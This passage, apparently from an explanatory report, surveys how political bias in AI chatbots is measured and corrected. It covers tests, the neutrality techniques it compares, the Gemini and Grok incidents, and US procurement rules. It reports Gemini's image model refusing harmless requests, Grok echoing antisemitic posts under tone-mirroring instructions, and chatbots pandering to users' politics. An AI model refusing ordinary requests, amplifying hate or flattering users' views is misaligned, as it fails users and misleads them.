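The word limit's effect is easy to explain, since 30 words barely hold one argument. The rest of the prompt has nothing to do with politics, yet removing it nearly halved GPT-5.5's figure again. Further trials suggested that the instruction about the title mattered more than the reading level, though the differences were within the margin of error. If the title instruction did matter more, this is perhaps because the word "essay" calls for a text that argues one side.

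The last step changed the questions instead of the prompt. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one, which left 19 of the 30. Judging by the percentages, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 36 of its 55 answers to the 11 dropped questions, and in 15 of its 95 answers to the other 19. One dropped question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Few Republicans would call conquest their party's position, so arguing only against it is hardly partisan. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, and the Post counted that answer as presenting both sides.

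The filter has a sensible purpose, but the critic chose the cut-off after reading the Post's results, and it leaves only 19 questions. If each counts as one observation, Claude's 0% is still compatible with one-sided answers to as many as 15% of similar questions.

### Both sides, but one winner

A model that always described both positions but recommended the left-wing one every time would be rated perfectly balanced under both the Post's method and the critic's repeat of it. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, regrade the answers to the 19 questions by stricter rules.

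Under the first rule, an answer leaned left if it showed any preference for the left's arguments. By that rule, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, although only 21.1% failed to treat the right's arguments seriously. The second rule was based on the whole answer, including its evidence, framing and final recommendation, and allowed for loaded questions, such as one that set government control of college courses against academic freedom. By that rule, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, most of them moderately, and 10.5% were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned left in 29.5% of answers by the first rule and 15.8% by the second.

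Graders therefore rated 16% of the same 95 GPT-5.5 answers as one-sided or 73% as left-leaning, depending on what they looked for. The lower figure is good evidence that the model doesn't normally leave out the right's arguments when people ask in the usual way. The higher figure suggests that its answers usually favor the left's arguments. However, as in the companies' own tests, the graders came from the same companies as the models they graded.

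Even the ranking of models can depend on who scores the answers. In the 2025 study, Americans rated answers to these questions, but accounts differ on which model they found most slanted. Stanford's account names OpenAI's models, while *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, says that people judged Grok the most left-wing. In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. The Post tested a later version of Grok, so the model may have changed, but the answers were also shorter, and one reporter, instead of 10,000 readers, scored them.

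### A questionnaire's empty centre

Questionnaires seem to avoid these problems, because the model only has to pick an option. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements with four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

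Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 configurations for each version of a model, varying the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average, as earlier studies had found, but changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In tests where the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, adding an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved their scores 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end.

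Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal this kind of instability. If C is the position a test reports and s is the configuration, the variance of C has two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first part is how much the result varies when the same test is repeated, and the second is how much the average result changes between configurations. Suppose a model's probability of agreeing with a statement is 51% under one wording and 49% under another. If the test samples the model's answers, they will be mixed under both wordings. If the test always takes the most probable answer, the model will agree every time under the first wording and disagree every time under the second. Repeats of either wording will then show no variation, and all the variation will appear in the second part. Debevc and colleagues found a shift of this kind when they made the models' choices less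 random, especially in the Qwen models. The Post's five repeats have a similar limit, since they measure only the first part.

A score near zero is also hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues worked out the test's secret scoring rule by submitting 372 sets of random answers. With the options in their usual order, a model that always picks the first one, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one, so it looks clearly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on the statements. To cancel out habits tied to an option's position or label, the researchers reversed the order of the options and of the letters or numbers that label them, and averaged the results. A model that has only such habits, or that guesses at random, then scores zero on both scales, although one that agrees with every statement can still score far from zero. The smallest model,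 Gemma 3 1B, scored near zero and so looked moderate, but it had chosen one of the two "strongly" options for 79% of the economic statements, and half of its choices pointed left and half right.

The study also tested whether a model's position on the political compass predicts its decisions. Persona prompts moved Gemma 3 12B from −2.73 on the economic scale to −7.42 when it played a Marxist and +6.94 when it played a believer in free markets. The researchers then asked models with political personas to decide whether posts were hate speech. Changing the persona had little effect on the probability a model assigned to "hate", with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second task, judging whether debate topics were positive or negative about their subject, left-wing personas reduced accuracy by about 10 points and right-wing ones by about 11. Compass position was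 therefore not a simple predictor of the models' decisions.

This evidence is limited to models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the second task had only 30 topics. The researchers changed the models' politics by assigning them roles, and have not yet tested whether a model's default position predicts its decisions. Still, a central compass score is not a good reason to expect balanced moderation from a model.

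### Told to name a candidate

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, two tests of voting advice gave very different results. The Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes the first, by a research team called Convovo. On 21 October the team asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times each. It instructed the models to name one candidate and not to hedge or merely list both sides. The models could search the web, and the team queried them through the developer interface, not the chatbot apps.

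| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those for the model's more frequent choice | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |

The percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. As a share of all answers, GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican 66% of the time, so the leans are still large and opposite. But a forced choice shows which candidate a model prefers, not how strongly. A model that always names the candidate it rates higher will give the same answers whether that candidate leads by one point out of 100 in every race or by 50. Khan and colleagues raised a similar doubt about a test that made GPT-4o choose which lives to save.

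The result also depended on the set-up. In a second run, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because Convovo made both changes at once, nobody can tell which one made Grok refuse. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the team hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. The test therefore measured Grok together with this text, which may have included instructions about politics. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused.

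The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the second test, in which Princeton researchers examined what people see in their own accounts. In the last four days before the election, 160 users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions through their ChatGPT accounts. A typical request for voting advice named the user's main concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for, without forbidding hedging. Two grader models found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers.

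The researchers also tested the effect of ChatGPT's memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each account sent every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and the graders rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which was which. Since two answers differ even when the settings are the same, the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

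memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

For example, suppose the two answers with memory score −1 and −2, and the two without memory score 0 and −1. The four gaps between an answer with memory and an answer without it average 1 point. The two gaps between answers in the same setting also average 1 point, so the memory effect is 0.

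In the preliminary results, the memory effect was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, through changes in emphasis rather than in sources or tone. Some shifts were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

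The two tests don't contradict each other. Convovo's shows which side a model takes when a developer's prompt tells it to choose, and Princeton's shows what ChatGPT users get when they ask for advice. Neither supports a claim about chatbots in general. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok consistently adapted their answers to users' politics in longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Its users were language models playing people with different outlooks without stating their ideology. Several turns of conversation may give a chatbot stronger clues about a user's politics than its memory does, or the simulated users may have been more obviously partisan than real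 ones.

### Where is the middle?

Most of these tests need a midpoint to measure from. One option is national opinion, which the study based on American readers' ratings used. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which Schaul notes that most Americans have supported for decades. Their answer leans left by that standard, but it would be mainstream in the European Union, where every member has abolished the death penalty. Readers within one country also disagree somewhat about where the middle is. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

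Political parties give a midpoint that is easier to locate, because they publish their positions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test that gave seven chatbots quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. It found that, apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed much in response to the shifting politics of Washington. But a model whose answers stay the same can still end up on a different side of the midpoint when a party moves. Suppose the parties are at −4 and +2, so the midpoint is −1 and a model at 0 is one point to its right. If the second party moves to +6, the midpoint becomes +1 and the unchanged model is one point to its left. Many Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs, for example, so a model trained on that evidence used to sound conservative, but the same answers now sound like opposition to the party.

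*Expert opinion* changes more slowly, and it is the right standard for what tariffs do to prices, but it can't settle how much higher prices matter compared with a steelworker's job. *World opinion* suits a chatbot with users everywhere, but somebody has to decide how to weight it. If every person counts equally, India and China supply more than a third of the total. The centre of the Political Compass doesn't correspond to any of these. Debevc and colleagues point out that the test's statements have hardly changed since 2001 and that nothing ensures (0, 0) is the average view of any living population.

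Many scholars go further and argue that political neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Gemini's answer on conquest supports this view, since presenting invasion as one of two reasonable options is a political act. But some midpoints still suit a purpose better than others. For example, a voter in Ohio who wants to understand a Senate race needs to know what Ohio's candidates disagree about, and world opinion would be a poor guide to that.

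The measurement of ChatGPT's memory compares an account's answers with one another, so it doesn't need a definition of the political centre. Graders only have to tell which of two answers is further left. But the method can't detect a lean that is the same with memory on and off.

### Facts that one side dislikes

The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a chatbot that had to defend them would be treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. Evidence can settle whether human activity is warming the climate, but disputes about which rights people have are partly about values, and a test that removed all such disputes would have few political questions left.

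The usual scoring can make an accurate model look biased on questions that evidence settles. Suppose 6 of 30 questions have a factual answer that suits the left. A model that gets all six right and presents both sides of the other 24 will give only left-leaning arguments in 20% of its answers. The tester could drop the six questions, but would then miss a model that accepts facts only when they suit one side. A better method is to pair well-established facts, one awkward for each side, and compare how readily the model states them. For example, the tester could pair the fact that human activity is warming the climate with the fact that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity.

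Many questions mix fact and value. Andrew Hall told the Post that with most political questions "you have to take the facts" and then add values of your own. For example, the Princeton researchers asked how tariffs had affected the country. The effect on prices is a factual matter, but whether the result was worth it depends on values. A single score for slant can't show whether a model got the economics wrong or favored one party's priorities, so a grader should score the facts and values separately.

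### Words, emphasis or choices

The remaining decision is whether to score which arguments the model presents, how much weight it gives them, or which option it picks. This decision and the choice of midpoint determine what the test measures.

| Test | What counts as neutral | What it scores | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Arguments from both American sides | Words: which positions appear in 30 words | Which side does the model leave out when space is short? |
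| Stricter grading of the repeat | Preferring neither side | Emphasis and recommendations | Does a full answer favour one side? |
| Stanford Graduate School of Business | What American readers see as unslanted | Readers' impressions | Do Americans of both parties notice a slant? |
| Brookings | The middle of a partisan scale | Choices in a quiz | Which party's supporters answer most like the model? |
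| Debevc and colleagues | Zero on a questionnaire from 2001 | Choices between levels of agreement | How far do wording, language and size move a model? |
| 林 | Not stated; perhaps an equal split | Choices of candidate | Which party does the model pick under orders to choose? |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | The same account's answers without memory | Emphasis, and any endorsement | Does knowing the user change the answer? |

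The forced-choice test has no agreed standard for a neutral result. A model might look balanced if it picked each party in half the races, followed the polls in each state, or judged every candidate by the same qualifications. The 97% figure is therefore strong evidence of a consistent preference, but not an exact measure of the model's bias.

The most useful test is the one closest to how people will use the model. A newspaper that wants summaries of bills should score emphasis, since a summary can mention every argument and still give one side the opening paragraph. A company building a voting guide needs to repeat Convovo's test with its own prompt, because the refusals in the ChatGPT app won't protect its customers. If the employer's screening tool must choose between two equally good applicants, one a Democratic volunteer and the other a Republican one, a lean too weak to notice in an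 essay could settle every tie the same way.

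## Filtering ideological bias and the side effects of correction

An employer can keep political bias out of applicant screening largely by leaving political information out of the screening tool's input, since screening doesn't require knowing which party an applicant supports. A chatbot's developer can't do that, because people ask chatbots about political topics such as tariffs and abortion. The developer has to decide what a balanced answer looks like and then get the model to produce one.

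### Removing the cue and fixing the criteria

Deleting party work from a résumé also deletes the experience gained there, so it is better to replace only the party's name. Before scoring, a program can change "ran a forty-person office for the Green Party" to "ran a forty-person office for a voluntary organisation". To check this step, the employer can run two résumés that differ only in the party's name through the program. The results should match word for word. If a language model does the rewriting and turns "ran" into "helped at" for one party only, the comparison will reveal it. Subtler clues to the applicant's politics will remain, such as a job at a trade union or a thesis on gun rights, and removing those would often remove relevant experience too.

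The employer should also set its criteria before anyone reads an application, because a recruiter who sees the candidates first can choose the reasons afterwards. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people chose between a streetwise and a well-educated candidate for police chief, and they gave more weight to whichever quality the man had. The bias disappeared when they committed to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex. Claude's shifting explanations for the IT specialist with a military career followed the same pattern, although the experiment tested sex bias in people rather than political bias in models. The criteria should include a rule for ties, such as a work-sample test or a lottery, so that a slight political preference can't decide them.

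### Asking for balance and training for it

The easiest way to make a chatbot more balanced is to ask for balance in the system prompt. In its prompt for the Claude app, Anthropic asks the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. The company reports that a system prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof, though it gives no figures for the same model with and without these instructions. The repeat of the Washington Post's test is better evidence that prompts matter, because even apolitical instructions changed the results.

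A prompt that asks for balance affects only the app that contains it. Businesses that use Claude through the API write their own instructions, and Anthropic doesn't require them to be even-handed. An employer that builds a screening tool through the API has to add its own safeguards.

Character training changes the model itself. Anthropic writes a list of traits in the first person and uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make the model more likely to give answers that fit them. In the process the company described in 2024, Claude generates messages that a user might send on a subject related to a trait, writes several replies to each and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. A reward model learns from these rankings and scores Claude's answers in further training. The politics of human raters therefore matters less, but a model that ranks its own answers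 may not detect its own slant.

One of the published traits is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge the importance of traditional values alongside progressive views. A third rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, so somebody has to decide when a persuasive essay becomes undue influence. A fourth is that it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. A model that took this too literally might leave a false belief uncorrected.

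Mythos 5.1 scored highly for even-handedness without a system prompt, so training can evidently produce most of a model's even-handedness. The score can't show how much of that effect came from the traits.

A developer can also base rewards on a rubric, a written list of faults and merits that a grader model applies to each answer. In one common method, the model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the average more likely. If four answers about rent control score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so training pushes towards the first answer and more strongly away from the last. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported gains from rubric rewards in medicine and science, where experts agree on much of what a good answer contains. A model can more easily satisfy a political rubric without being fair. If the grader rewards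 words like "however", the model can learn to add a token caveat to a one-sided essay. A grader that checks only whether two opposing essays are equally good will also pass two that are equally weak.

### Changing the sources or the internals

Changing the sources that a chatbot finds on the web may not change its political leaning. Brookings tested Truth Search, a chatbot from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. It cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on two political quizzes. The articles often had little to do with the question, and the quiz questions were about preferences, which a news story may not supply. Drawing on outlets from both sides should help more when a user asks what happened or what each party proposes.

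Fine-tuning had a stronger effect on Gab's Arya, which scored in the most right-wing category of one of the quizzes. But Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when Brookings repeated them, and it garbled some of the options into phrases like "ly agreeStrong". In the Washington Post's later test, half of Arya's responses gave only left-leaning arguments, perhaps because a political lean trained into short answers doesn't carry over to explanations.

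Steering the model's activations is more direct. In a 2025 study, Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein asked three small open models to write as various members of the US Congress. They found parts of the models whose activations tracked how liberal or conservative each member's voting record was. Pushing those activations one way or the other made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative. A developer could use this to offset a political lean, but would still need a midpoint to aim for.

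The alternative is to erase the political direction, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender. That might suit a screening tool, which doesn't need the information, but in a chatbot it could damage the knowledge the model needs to explain how the parties differ.

### Eight approximations of neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no technique can make a model fully neutral. They share the view that a middle position is still a position, and add that even the aim of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some movements reject. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's real intentions are hidden. Training text also contains its writers' views, and raters add their own. Because models choose words partly at random, a model that is neutral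 on average can still give a slanted answer.

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and on that basis Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a model's behaviour as a whole, and the last to all the models on the market.

| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
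| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing one side more often is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | The model offers a related fact instead | The fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone has to define "reasonable", and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence the reader |
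| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't tailor advice to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users meet fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | People who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users may get contradictory answers, and most current models lean the same way |

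A developer can't adopt all eight approaches, since a model can't both ignore a user's politics and mirror them. Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing by the type of question. A question about where to vote should get a direct answer, a question about abortion should get several views, and a request for help with something harmful should get a refusal. Avoidance suits cases where a balanced overview isn't feasible, but it can still imply a view. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, it may seem to recommend that share.

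Fisher and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 against this scheme. On political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 20.8%. The researchers also wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought deserved direct answers. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of these directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. The researchers chose which responses to prefer, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, so the figures are more useful for showing that models handle such questions differently than for ranking them.

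### When balance misstates the evidence

If Claude treats a basic human right as one opinion among several, some people will see this as fair and others as a failure to state something obvious. The objection is stronger for factual questions. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment can make a less credible claim look as good as a well-supported one. They add that the quality of information may differ between political camps, in which case a model that gives each camp equal space has to include worse material.

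News coverage that gives opposing views equal space can obscure how far experts agree. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied climate coverage in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 and found that just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, long after most climate scientists had come to emphasise the human ones. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel of economists took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling near-unanimity from real division. A chatbot that gives each position one paragraph could have the same effect.

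But developers can also treat a question as settled too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made, and it stopped that May, as the debate over the virus's origin reopened. A model trained on such a rule would have kept treating the question as settled until somebody retrained it.

Developers can avoid false balance by having a model present opposing views only on the parts of a question that evidence can't decide, and state the rest as firmly as the evidence allows. An answer about a carbon tax can include a plain statement that burning fossil fuels warms the climate, a range for the tax's likely effect on prices, and the arguments for and against making drivers pay. Such an answer takes longer than a two-sided summary, and developers must still judge which parts of the question evidence can decide.

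### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app drew Nazi soldiers and America's Founding Fathers as people of several races. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called the app's biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff (Michigan Public, 2024).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation for the feature's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people because users all over the world ask for pictures of, for example, football players or someone walking a dog, and Google didn't want them to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless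 requests because it misclassified them as sensitive.

It was reasonable to make image models vary the people they draw for a prompt such as "a doctor", which has no correct race. A model that always draws a white man treats one group as the default. But the same correction produced false pictures of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence, who were all white.

### Grok's sixteen hours

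In July 2025, Elon Musk was trying to move the chatbot Grok away from what he saw as left-wing answers. When Grok gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the reply idiotic and promised a fix. By the next day, Brookings reports, a new version gave low birth rates instead. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

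Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation from xAI, Grok's developer. A code update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and observed what changed. They blamed three passages, which together led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread instead of refusing to join in. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

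Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to a different line, deliberately added the previous weekend, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. Only xAI could run the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed. None of the quoted lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content presumably came from the training text and the posts Grok was answering. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

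### A broad instruction in the wrong place

The two companies were correcting in opposite political directions but made much the same mistake. Each gave its system a broad instruction that suited the cases its staff had in mind, and the system also applied it where it did harm. "Show a range of people" suits pictures of dog walkers, but not pictures of the Founding Fathers.َّ"Reflect the tone of the post" is fine when the post is a joke about football, but harmful in a thread full of hate speech. The instruction to reflect tone is a crude form of what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, with no limit on what the model may reflect.

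Ordinary testing can easily miss such failures. Suppose one request in 200 is for a historical scene. A tester who tries 50 typical requests has a 78% chance of seeing none (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78), and will then conclude that the correction works. A million user requests would include about 5,000 for historical scenes.

Developers should therefore write down where an instruction stops applying and test it on cases where it should and shouldn't apply, such as "a nurse" and "a Viking". The employer has to do this too. If it tells the screening tool never to hold political activity against an applicant, it should check how the tool treats a campaign treasurer who went to prison for stealing campaign funds.

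### What Washington asks of vendors

The Gemini pictures helped shape American policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

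Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum known as M-26-04, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend. Every new contract for a language model has to address both principles, and vendors must supply at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
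- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts, content filters, bias test methods and results, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It should avoid demanding trade secrets such as the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules exempt national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the Office extends them.

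The memo sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, so agencies have applied it in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a clause that bars a model's default answers from favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, using pairs of opposing prompts where feasible, and fix any material bias at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment. For now, the clause does not apply to the contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories.

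The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first proposed stricter terms and then relaxed them. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma. The draft would have let the government test models against benchmarks it didn't have to disclose, and a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have had to pay to shut the system down. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a later draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

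The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops the ban on partisan judgments and requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. It isn't obvious how a clause without the ban satisfies a memo that requires contracts to address both principles. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

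By contrast, the Pentagon calls compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The memo includes model contract language that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

### Accountability or political control

Supporters see M-26-04 as ordinary accountability. Arrieta, a former chief information officer of the health department, says in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) that the guidance doesn't ban any models but requires "truth, provenance, and accountability at the contract level". There is a good case for the disclosures in particular, because a citizen who uses an agency's chatbot can't switch to a competitor, and a buyer that sees the system prompt and bias tests can judge a model better, whichever party is in power.

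Critics object mainly to the principles. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations told GSA in August that its draft requirements were technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. An official who can choose the test and interpret an undefined standard can fail almost any model. A developer that fears losing contracts may therefore adjust its model to please whoever is in office. Arrieta also concedes that implementation details could introduce risk. GSA's retreat addresses some of this criticism, but its clause still lets the government decide what to test for.

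A more specific criticism is that the policy treats one side's corrections for group bias as ideology. Brookings notes that the order lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as examples of ideological bias. People on the left use these ideas to explain unequal treatment, and some are also subjects of research. The order's wording doesn't distinguish between model output that describes evidence, such as experiments in which employers preferred White names, and output that makes partisan claims, such as blaming every racial gap on racism. The order also names no comparable dogma on the right.

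One defense of the order is that it targets distortion rather than fairness. Gemini's pictures were false, and the order also opposes discrimination by race or sex. Vought's memo omits the words "such as DEI" when it restates the order's neutrality principle, and the Energy Department requires vendors to look for demographic bias. A developer that discloses its corrections may also comply, since the ban covers only judgments that users can't readily see.

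This reply works better for the memo than for the order, because the order's list of examples is still one-sided and any official who applies the order can use it as a guide. Suppose a vendor finds that its model penalises applicants for writing in African American English, as the models in Törnberg's tests did, and retrains the model to remove the penalty. The vendor could fairly call this a gain in accuracy. An official who started from the order's list could call it DEI, and neither the order nor the memo contains a test for deciding which description is right.
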